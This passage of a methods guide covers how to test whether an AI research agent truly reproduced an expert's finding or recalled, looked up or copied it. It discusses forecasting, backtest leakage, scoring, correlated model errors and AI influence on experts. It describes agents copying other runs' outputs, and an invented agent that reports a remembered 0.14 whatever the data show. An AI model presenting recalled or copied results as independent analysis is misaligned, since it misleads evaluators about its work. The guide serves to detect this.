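Better records would make these searches easier. Adamczewski and Bloom note that people who announce AI solutions often don't publish their prompts, so a mathematician may have supplied more of the idea than outsiders can see. Their own benchmark is better documented. Epoch AI (2026) reports that people or AI systems have solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems since August, and that every model tested up to late October had a knowledge cutoff before the first of those solutions. Epoch AI has also published transcripts of some of its own successful attempts.

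The evaluator needs to do a search for the voucher test too, but for the age limit instead of the 0.14. Suppose the evaluator finds an older report on the same survey, by a different team, that also excluded people over 57 because they were about to draw a pension. The agent may have learned the rule from that report, or from several others like it. The chance of an independent agent choosing the same limit would then be higher than the 2% in the earlier table, so the match would be weaker evidence that the agent had copied from the economist.

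## Forecasting results that do not yet exist

A search for an earlier source can never prove that there isn't one, but an evaluator can avoid this problem by asking the agent to predict a result that nobody has yet. Suppose the economist is about to run the voucher programme in a second city and survey the participants two years later. Before the programme starts, the agent predicts its effect on earnings and gives a probability that the estimate will exceed 0.10 SD. The evaluator deposits a dated copy of the forecast with someone outside the project. The agent can't have recalled or looked up the estimate, because no training text, web page or file contains it.

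Shadow evaluations and papers published after the cutoff give weaker protection than forecasting, because somebody already has those results and could leak them. Forecasting also gives less protection once data collection begins. If the second survey is half finished, an interim table may already be in somebody's slides.

### Why tests on past events leak

To avoid waiting two years for an answer, researchers often run a *backtest*. They choose a past date, limit the agent to information from before it, and ask about events that have since happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why restricting the search doesn't make a backtest equivalent to a real forecast.

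The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal the answers. In 2021, someone could sensibly have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. But an agent given that question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and a yes could not yet be graded. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting for reasons like this.

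Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports can also give away their answers, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset right.

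Search results can leak information about later events even when every page predates the cutoff. A search for "wuhan", restricted to pages from before December 2018, returned prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology. Paleka and colleagues suspect that the search engine ranked them highly because of what people searched for during the pandemic, though they can't confirm it.

Research backtests have similar problems. If an evaluator asks in 2026 whether a trial registered in 2023 found a significant effect, the agent can guess from the question that the trial finished and that somebody reported the result. Researchers are more likely to publish clear effects than null ones, so "yes" is more likely to be correct than it would have been if the question had been asked in 2023. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions that the evaluator could have resolved by now whatever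 the answer was. For trials, that would mean tracking down the results of every study in a registry that was due to finish by a certain date, including those that found no significant effect.

### Scoring forecasts

For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the *Brier score*:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

The score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of "yes" and *y* is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no. Lower scores are better. Suppose the agent gives an 80% chance that the second city's estimate will exceed 0.10 SD. If the estimate is 0.13, the agent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it is 0.06, the agent scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

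Exaggerating its confidence worsens an agent's score on average. If the true chance is 80%, an agent that says 80% can expect a score of 0.16, while one that says 100% can expect 0.20 (lower is better).

A single forecast shows very little, since an agent that knows nothing about vouchers could also say 80% and be right. Comparing two good forecasters takes a surprisingly large number of questions. Suppose the agent's average Brier score is 0.01 better than an expert's, and the difference between their scores on the same question has a standard deviation of 0.15. To have an 80% chance of detecting the agent's advantage at the 5% significance level, the evaluator needs

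*n* = (2.8 × 0.15 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 1,760 questions.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection.

That figure assumes the questions are unrelated. If they come in groups of ten that depend on the same event, such as an election, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the evaluator needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many questions, or about 4,900. Related questions also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who treats the election result as certain will do either very well or very badly on the whole group. On a leaderboard with many entrants, the top forecaster may have gambled this way and guessed correctly.

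Average Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable without some adjustment for difficulty. For events that happen 5% of the time, an agent that always forecasts 5% already scores 0.0475, so an agent that predicts them perfectly, and scores 0, gains little.

### AI against expert forecasters

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the best-known tournament of this sort, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It uses only questions that are still unresolved when the forecasters submit their answers. Half of each round's 500 questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other half follow templates based on regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The humans used for comparison are superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests.

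In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

Cassi's system has a small lead over the superforecasters on market questions. ForecastBench converts difficulty-adjusted Brier scores to an index on which 50 corresponds to coin-flip guessing and 100 to perfect foresight, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). By August, Cassi's system had 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. The gap in adjusted Brier scores was less than 0.005, while the 95% confidence interval around each average was more than 0.03 wide.

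The comparison with humans also rests on very few questions. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, and only 57 of the market questions they answered have resolved. The AI systems answered different questions later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

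The forecasting site Metaculus makes a cleaner comparison in a series called FutureEval, where people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Metaculus says it chooses a team of ten bots by their scores on questions the humans don't answer, so that bots don't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. The team then competes with ten professional forecasters, called Pros.

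A score of zero in these results means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That doesn't prove the teams are equally good, because the test could have missed a modest lead for either side. In the spring, with 99 shared questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

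People and bots compete individually in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot led the summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places. The standings were not final, and de Neufville works with Preseen, which builds such bots.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, though "equal" fits the FutureEval results better than "beat". He also lists areas where this success may not carry over. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. In the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, but OpenAI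 published its Navier–Stokes solution in September.

The weakness on conditional questions matters for research because many expert analyses are about what would happen if a policy changed. If the second voucher city assigns vouchers at random, the evaluator can avoid a conditional question by asking what estimate the trial will report, since that result will eventually be observed.

### Copying the crowd

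Even when a result doesn't exist yet, an agent can still copy other people's predictions of it. This is easy on ForecastBench, where tournament questions come with the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. If traders put a 36% chance on an event, the agent can answer "36%" without doing any research.

Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, as of August 11, a forecaster who submitted every supplied price unchanged would have scored about 70.9 on the market questions. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better.

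Dominus also tested 527 entries individually and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The calculation uses the market price on the due date, although the post says it uses the price that entrants saw. The due-date price is ten days newer and more accurate, which makes the test somewhat harsh on the forecasters.

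ForecastBench's baseline runs show most clearly how much the price helps, because the same models answer the same questions with and without it. Their median score was 51.5 without the price, barely better than coin-flip guessing, and 68.1 with it, so nearly all of their improvement over guessing came from the price. The superforecasters also had the prices, and one wrote that the current figure of 36% seemed about right.

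*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared models' forecasts with market prices from the date of each model's training cutoff. The models' Brier scores were 1.61 to 2.64 times as high as the market's. The models had to rely on what they had learned in training, so an agent that searches for news should do better. Still, the gap shows how much a weak forecaster can gain from copying the market's prices.

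77 ForecastBench entries had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, but Dominus notes that this correlation doesn't show how the entries' answers were produced.

Experts may publish what they expect a study to find before its results exist. For example, economists may have posted predictions of the second voucher trial, and the trial's registration may list the sample as large enough to detect an effect of 0.15 SD. An agent that reads this and forecasts 0.15 SD has copied an expert's expectation.

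### Keeping the crowd's forecast separate

The simplest remedy is to hide the crowd's forecast. Metaculus keeps the Pros' predictions from the bots for this reason. For the voucher trial, the evaluator could collect predictions from several economists and keep them sealed until the agent submits its own.

If the crowd's forecast is public, such as a market price, the evaluator should save it when the agent submits its own. If the two forecasts are made a month apart, the later one benefits from a month of extra news. The evaluator can also run the agent with and without the market price, as ForecastBench does with its baseline models.

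It is then possible to test whether the agent's forecast adds information to the crowd's. The evaluator blends the two, giving the agent a weight of *w* and the crowd 1 − *w*. The blend's average Brier score is

(1 − *w*) × crowd's score + *w* × agent's score − *w*(1 − *w*) × *D*,

where *D* is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. The last term lowers the blend's score, so an agent that is slightly less accurate than the crowd can still improve on it if the two disagree often enough. The table uses invented scores and gives the agent a third of the weight.

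| Agent | Crowd's score | Agent's score | *D* | Blend's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typically differs from the crowd by 20 percentage points | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.0400 | 0.094 |
| Copies the crowd, with changes of about 2 points | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.0004 | 0.100 |

The copier looks like the better forecaster when each agent is scored alone, but only the other agent makes the blend more accurate than the crowd. The evaluator should choose the blend's weight using earlier questions, because a weight fitted to the test questions will make the blend look better than it is.

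*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a test like this on heavily traded prediction markets. The best combination of the AI system's forecasts and the market price gave the system about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone, so the system must have contributed something that wasn't in the price. If adding an agent's forecasts doesn't improve accuracy, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may have copied the crowd or may have worked independently and found nothing the crowd didn't already know.

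### Predicting the results of experiments

Predicting laboratory results is closer to an expert analysis than answering tournament questions about elections and car sales. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the set-up of real experiments and asked them to rank the conditions by the measured outcome. In one task, the agents ranked 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product each would yield. They had up to eight hours, a computer with a GPU, and web access. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0.

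Of the 116 tasks, 100 came from papers published since January 2025, so the answers were online. Agents were instructed not to use the original study, to stop if they came across its results, and to disclose anything they remembered. In 42% of the scored runs, the agent reported remembering results. These tasks are a backtest, and Tu and colleagues treat them with appropriate caution.

The other 16 tasks used unpublished laboratory results. Tu and colleagues tested 13 configurations, each a combination of a model, an agent program and a reasoning setting. Twelve ranked the results significantly better than chance. Among the 11 that completed at least nine of these tasks, average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.41. About half of the 11 did better on the unpublished tasks than on the published ones. This is some evidence that recall and retrieval hadn't inflated the published scores much, although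 the two sets contain different experiments and the averages are imprecise.

Random ranking is an easy baseline to beat, though, because general knowledge of chemistry is enough. Every configuration scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking ten battery electrolytes by how well they conduct, but between −0.55 and 0.07 when ranking the same kind of electrolyte by the range of voltages it can withstand. The 16 tasks also come from only four series of experiments, so they amount to fewer than 16 independent tests. And the laboratories had already made the measurements when the agents ran, so the test relied on keeping the results secret, which is a weaker safeguard than having the agents forecast before anyone has the result.

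The agents' rankings on the published tasks had an average correlation of 0.52 with each other, but only 0.33 with the measurements. Tu and colleagues trace this partly to shared rules of thumb. For instance, agents tended to rank conditions in order of temperature or concentration even when the real outcome rose and then fell. So if five agents separately predict that vouchers will raise earnings by 0.12 SD, an evaluator shouldn't count this as five confirmations, because the agents may all be applying the same prior belief.

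GPT-6 Astra also scored no better at its highest reasoning setting than at medium, though it ran almost five times as long. The agents' confidence was a poor guide to their scores. In the 63 reports where the agent predicted its own score, the median prediction was 0.61 and the median result was 0.49, and the predictions were almost unrelated to the results. People seem to be better at judging when they will be right. In *SciPredict*, human experts correctly answered 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of those they considered unpredictable.

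### Predicting experiments before running them

An evaluator can create new results instead of finding someone who has kept one secret. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. The models made each change, retrained the system and recorded its new score. Five models then predicted the new score from the old score, the code and the proposed change.

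Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It correctly predicted whether the score would improve or worsen for 82% of the changes, and its predictions shared about half of their variation with the actual results (R² = 0.49). The weakest model, Kimi K3, got the direction right for 69% of them, with an R² of 0.13.

Nobody had published these exact results, so a model was very unlikely to have recalled them. But the tasks come from past competitions on the website Kaggle, and people have discussed online what works in such competitions. A model could predict that a change would help because it recalled a competitor's advice.

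Figures from Bansal and colleagues imply that Opus 5.5's predictions were slightly too extreme, because when it predicted a change of 1 SD, the actual change averaged about 0.8 SD (0.49 ÷ 0.61). Bansal and colleagues instead conclude that all five models underestimate how much a change will matter, because an actual change of 1 SD corresponded to a predicted change of only 0.61 SD for Opus 5.5. That comparison is less useful because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show the same pattern, since a forecaster who is unsure should predict close to the average.

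This test also estimates how often a research agent could guess a result correctly. Without running the experiment, Opus 5.5 could correctly report whether a change of this kind had helped about four times in five.

Models had already done well at predicting the results of studies of people. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions were at least as good as those of human forecasters. Their correlation with the real effects stayed high for studies that were not yet public at the model's training cutoff, so recall can't explain most of their accuracy. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues found in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science* that GPT-4 matched a group of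 119 human experts at predicting the results of a large experiment on emotions and gender, while GPT-3.5 did not.

The longest-running example is CASP, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, held every two years since 1994. Laboratories that have worked out a protein's structure, or are about to, give the organisers its amino-acid sequence before releasing the structure. Teams predict the structure from the sequence, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory's result. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods.

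CASP works because a protein's structure can be checked precisely and because laboratories agree to hold back their results for a few months. The system AlphaFold 2 had learned from the many structures already in public archives. This is legitimate, since economists also learn from earlier trials. AlphaFold 2's score showed that it could predict structures it had never seen, but not whether it had worked out or remembered the structures in its training data.

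### What a forecast means for an earlier match

The same limit applies to the voucher study. Suppose the agent forecasts an effect of 0.12 SD in the second city, before any result exists to look up, and the trial then reports 0.13. The agent evidently knows something about what training vouchers do, and a long series of such forecasts would be good evidence of ability. But the forecast doesn't show where the agent got 0.14 for the first study, when the economist's paper was already online and the agent could have looked up the answer.

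A good forecasting record can make the earlier match less impressive, because an agent that forecasts well is more likely to have guessed 0.14 without opening the data.

Forecasting also tests a different skill from analysis. The agent never cleans the survey data, chooses a sample or fits a regression, so it could forecast well and still be unable to reproduce a simple table.

The evaluator can test both skills by adding a second stage. When the new survey is complete, the agent and the economist receive the data on the same day, analyse them separately, and deposit their conclusions before seeing each other's. Suppose the agent forecast 0.12 but now reports 0.03, and the economist reports 0.02. The agent can't have recalled or looked up the economist's result, and its forecast shows that it wouldn't have guessed 0.03, so the data must have changed its answer.

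If the economist has written an analysis plan, it should stay sealed until both analyses are finished, so that the agent has to choose its own method too.

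## Combining the checks into a verdict

After running several of these checks on the voucher agent, an evaluator must judge whether the agent reached its conclusion independently and how much its agreement should raise confidence in the economist's finding. The answers can differ, because the agent could work independently and still overlook the same footnote about monthly earnings that the economist overlooked. In that case, their agreement on the northern effect wouldn't make that effect correct.

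### What an agreement is worth

Three probabilities determine how much the agent's agreement with the expert should change a reader's confidence in the conclusion. Let *m* be the chance that the agent repeats the expert's conclusion from memory, a web page or a file. Let *a* be the chance that an independent analysis agrees with the expert when the expert is right, and *b* the chance that it agrees when the expert is wrong.

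If the expert is right, the agent may agree because it repeats the conclusion, which has probability *m*. Or it may analyse the data independently and get the same answer, which has probability (1 − *m*)*a*. The total chance of agreement is *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*. If the expert is wrong, *b* takes the place of *a*. Dividing one total by the other gives the likelihood ratio, here for whether the expert is right:

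likelihood ratio = (*m* + (1 − *m*)*a*) ÷ (*m* + (1 − *m*)*b*)

The table uses *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1, for a reader who initially gives the expert a 50% chance of being right.

| Chance of repeating (*m*) | Chance of agreement if the expert is right | Chance of agreement if the expert is wrong | Likelihood ratio | New chance that the expert is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
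| 0.3 | 86% | 37% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 94% | 73% | 1.3 | 56% |

Copying raises the chance of agreement much more when the expert is wrong than when the expert is right, because an independent analysis would usually have disagreed with a wrong conclusion. The ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ *m*. With *m* = 0.3, even a flawless independent analysis (*a* = 1 and *b* = 0) would multiply the odds by only 3.3.

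The evaluator should estimate *m* without considering the match, because the formula already accounts for it. For example, if *m* = 0.3 and the expert has a 50% chance of being right, the chance that the agent copied rises to 49% once it agrees with the expert, but putting 0.49 back into the formula would count the match twice. The evaluator can also use the guessing baseline to include lucky guesses in *m* because, much like copying, they are roughly as likely when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right.

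The calculation is simpler when the agent disagrees with the expert. An agent that repeats the expert never disagrees, so *m* cancels out and the ratio is (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *b*), or 0.22 here. A disagreement would lower a 50% chance that the expert is right to 18%, no matter how likely copying had seemed beforehand.

### Estimating how often independent analyses agree

Competent analysts often disagree, so *a* can be well below 1. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, each agent received the data, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. An AI auditor rejected about a third of the 4,946 runs. For a question about television news and political views, the remaining runs still produced estimates ranging from negative to positive.

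The value of *a* depends heavily on how precisely the question specifies what to measure. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for one investment fund. When the agents estimated the trend in the quoted spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices), the middle half of their estimates spanned 0.43 percentage points a year. For trading volume, the middle half spanned 10.7 points. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that measured it in shares typically found a decline of 4.6%.

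An evaluator can measure this sensitivity for a particular paper. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the defensible choices in an analysis, another discards the invalid ones, and a third runs many combinations of the remaining choices. The system reproduced the original estimates of all ten published papers they tried. But the share of combinations that preserved the sign and statistical significance of a paper's headline result ranged from 0 to 78%. The ten papers weren't a random sample, and the system often applied stricter significance tests than the papers had. Each assessment cost $28 to $96.

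A match is also stronger evidence of copying when few defensible analyses give the published result. If only 10% do, an independent agent would rarely reach that result, so a match multiplies the odds of copying by 10.

The value of *b* depends on how many wrong answers are possible. Two analysts who make unrelated mistakes are unlikely to report the same wrong number, but they could easily report the same wrong direction. They are also more likely to agree on a wrong answer if they tend to make the same mistakes.

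### Ten runs are not ten witnesses

If the voucher agent reports 0.14 in ten separate runs, it may seem to have confirmed the result ten times. But the same model makes similar choices each time, and averaging the runs doesn't remove the errors they share. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of *r*, then *n* runs contain about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

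Ten runs with a correlation of 0.6 count as 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.6. A hundred runs would count as only 1.7.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two search agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a set of tasks that require reasoning and tools. They measured the share of variation in correctness that came from differences between questions, which equals the correlation between two runs on the same question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, and was 0.63 for GPT-5 on the hardest questions. Both models are now old, and analysing a survey is a different task, so an evaluator should measure *r* again where possible.

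Even 1.6 is too high if the model remembers the answer, because it can repeat it in every run. The limit of 1 ÷ *m* therefore applies to all ten runs together. If there is a 30% chance that the model is repeating the economist, no number of matching runs can multiply the odds by more than 3.3. Repeated runs are still worth doing because they show how consistently the agent gets the result.

Each run must also be isolated from the others. In Gao and Xiao's early trials, agents without isolation found and copied other agents' outputs. Later, when the team deliberately showed agents the five top-rated reports, the range of estimates within some groups shrank by 80 to 99%. The agents seem to have been imitating rather than learning which method was better, since on trading volume, 87% of those that had measured dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to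 dollars.

### Different models share mistakes

Using a second company's model adds less independence than one might expect, because models from different companies often fail on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

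Later work shows the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Confidence didn't expose shared errors in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) either. GPT-4.1 and Claude models were confident in the wrong answers they shared, though there were only 12 such answers and the overlap could have been chance.

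In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for the effective number to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of those errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share, but that wouldn't make the models more independent of each other.

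Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows what such a correlation does to an agreement. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. Both are wrong on 1% of questions if their errors are independent, but on about 4.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.39. That correlation raises the chance that the second model is wrong when the first is wrong from 10% to 45%. This chance is the *b* in the agreement formula. Their agreement then multiplies the odds that they are right by about 2 instead of 9, even though neither has copied anything.

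Gorbett and colleagues also found that pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That rate rose slightly when the models' judgements were measured another way. These figures come from classifiers applied to the models' internal activity, not from written answers, and the claims were much simpler than a research question. The results still suggest that an evaluator should consider a second model's accuracy as well as its maker.

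A second model may still bring a different method. When Gao and Xiao's agents measured market efficiency, 87% of those running Claude Sonnet chose one kind of measure and all of those running Claude Opus chose another. But none of the 150 agents used an approach to estimating trends that 58% of human teams had used in an earlier study of similar questions. The agents' instructions may have discouraged that approach, but an independent human analyst could still bring a method that more AI runs would not.

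### When the expert used the same AI

The expert's conclusion can also depend on the model. If the economist planned the voucher analysis with help from the model that the evaluator is now testing, a matching conclusion may reflect the model's own earlier advice.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial of how strongly AI agents' advice affects experts. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code. The specialists had to estimate an advisory programme's effect on farms and recommend whether to expand or end it. They faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and another was whether to weight farms equally or by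 production (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the specialists didn't know its preference had been assigned. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

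The agent's preference on the final recommendation shifted participants' recommendations by an estimated 17 percentage points, but this effect wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Neither weakness casts much doubt on the 86%, which is far from chance and comes from random assignment.

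Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, because both options were defensible. The AI may even have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. It also relays the researchers' warning that many teams using one model could produce a false consensus.

The trial's figures suggest how large that problem could be. Suppose an expert and a research agent use the same model for four unrelated decisions, each with two options, and the model consistently favours one option in each. If the agent always chooses the favoured option and the expert does so 86% of the time, they will make the same four choices in 55% of cases (0.86⁴), compared with 6% for two analysts choosing at random. The agent could therefore share the expert's unusual choices without having seen the paper, so those choices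 are weaker evidence of copying. Their agreement is also weaker evidence that the finding is right.

This is a minor concern for the voucher paper, which is three years old and predates tools like Claude Code. It is more serious for the new and unpublished analyses that protect best against recall, because their authors are more likely to have worked with an AI. A general question about AI use isn't enough, given how few specialists in the trial mentioned the agent. The evaluator should ask for the expert's AI conversations, or for a dated analysis plan that the expert wrote before consulting a model.

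### An invented case with conflicting checks

The following case and all its probabilities are invented. The evaluator decides in advance that an estimate within 0.02 of the economist's 0.14 counts as a match, then repeats the voucher test with masked files and no network. The agent leaves out people who already draw a pension, whereas the economist left out everyone over 57. The agent reports 0.13.

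The paper was public before the model's training ended, so the evaluator starts with a 30% chance that the agent remembered the answer. The evaluator adds a 10% chance that the agent read it in a file that the masking missed, which leaves a 60% chance that the agent worked it out. For each check, the evaluator estimates how likely the result would be under each explanation, multiplies that estimate by the explanation's current chance, and rescales the three products to add up to 100%.

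| Result of the check | Chance if the agent read the answer | Chance if it remembered the answer | Chance if it worked the answer out | New chance that it worked the answer out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log contains no trace of the economist's result | 5% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| The model answers "unknown" to 30 recall prompts | 100% | 60% | 100% | 76% |
| The script runs on the supplied data, and the transcript gives a reason for each choice | 60% | 60% | 90% | 83% |
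| The follow-through score is 0.16 | 50% | 50% | 1% | 9% |

The follow-through score reverses the verdict suggested by the three favourable results, that the agent worked independently. The evaluator ran the agent ten times with the original survey and ten times with an altered one whose correct answer was −0.05. With the original survey, the agent's estimates averaged 0.13. With the altered survey, it reported about −0.06 in two runs. In the other eight, it wrote that someone had probably miscoded the voucher column and gave 0.14 as the likely effect. Its average estimate fell by only 0.03, although the correct answer fell by 0.19.

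The clean log and the low score conflict, but the score matters much more. Even a perfect log would look the same whether the agent remembered the answer or worked it out, whereas the low score is 50 times as likely if the agent remembered it. The "unknown" answers are only weak evidence that the agent didn't remember the answer, because the evaluator expected the probe to miss 60% of remembered results.

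The verdict depends heavily on the 1% in the last row. An agent that had never seen the paper might also distrust a negative effect. Two extra versions of the test make that explanation unlikely here. The agent accepted the same altered data when they described an invented programme, and it still reported about 0.14 when the evaluator kept the real names and changed the effect to 0.30. Without those versions, the evaluator might put the chance of such a low score from an independent agent at 20% instead of 1%. The chance that the agent worked the answer out would then be 66%.

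The agent's 0.13 came from a real regression, but the altered runs suggest that the agent would have reported about 0.14 whatever the data showed. The evaluator should therefore treat the match as repetition, even if the agent's forecast for the second city is good.

With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1, the agreement would multiply the odds that the economist is right by 3.3 based on the first three checks alone. The fourth check reduces that factor to 1.07, so a reader who began at 50% should end at about 52% rather than 77%.

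The agent's code still has some value, because anyone can rerun it and confirm that a different, defensible sample gives 0.13. The agent may have chosen that sample because the estimate was close to the figure the agent remembered, so the next step is to run the other defensible samples.

Suppose instead that the log shows the agent read the economist's result, but its follow-through is close to 1 in later runs without the leak. Those runs show that the agent can work from the data, but they don't show that it did so in the run where it saw the answer. The evaluator should discard the contaminated run and base the verdict on the clean ones.

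### What each check contributes

The cost of a check depends mostly on how many agent runs and how much human work it needs. Gao and Xiao's experiment with 150 agents took 450 runs and cost $1,558, or about $3.50 a run, so the 20 runs behind the follow-through score might cost $70. Preparing a convincing altered survey would probably cost more.

| Check | What it can exclude | What it leaves open | Main cost |
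|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis newer than the training data | Recall of the published paper | Earlier drafts, web searches, guessing | Finding the first public trace, again for each new model |
| Unpublished analysis | Recall and retrieval, if nothing has leaked | Guessing, the expert's own use of AI | Persuading a researcher to share it and finding graders |
| Closed-book probe | Easy guessing, if forced guesses rarely match | Recall that needs a cue from the data | Some 60 short answers from the model |
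| Masked files and no network | Retrieval, except from leaks that the masking missed | Recall, guessing | Hours of checking by hand |
| Complete log | Retrieval that the search terms can detect | Recall | Recording software and time to search the log |
| Altered data | A conclusion that ignores the data | A remembered method | Preparing the files, plus 20 or more runs |
| Transcript and code | A number that no computation produced | Unstated recall, a choice of sample guided by memory | Hours of expert reading |
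| Forecast | Recall and retrieval of the new result | The source of any earlier match, copied predictions | Waiting for the result |
| Second model | One model's peculiar mistakes | Mistakes that both models make | Another full set of runs |

Reviewing only the final report takes little effort but is a poor substitute for these checks. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, agents with different personas often reached opposing conclusions, yet 86% of their reports passed an AI review of their methods and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts.

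### Reporting the verdict

The wording of the verdict should reflect what the evaluator has tested, because "the agent replicated the finding" could describe anything from a copied number to a careful new analysis. Each phrase below also requires everything in the rows above it.

| Wording | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| "Matched the result" | A match within a tolerance set in advance |
| "Computed the result from the data" | Code that produces the result using only the supplied files |
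| "Computed the result with no sign of a leak" | Masked files, a complete log without the answer, and a probe that found no recall |
| "Reached a conclusion that follows the data" | A follow-through score near 1 over enough runs, using the real names |
| "Reached it independently" | A low guessing baseline, good evidence against recall, and no unresolved conflict between checks |

The last phrase should also say whether the agent was independent of only the expert's conclusion or of the expert's method too. If a check gives a bad result, the report should mention it in the same sentence as the match.

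A short form can hold the rest. Here it is filled in for the invented case:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Expert analysis | Voucher study, effect of 0.14 SD, public for three years |
| Agent | Exact model version, settings and end of training data |
| Match | 0.13, with a tolerance of 0.02 set before the run |
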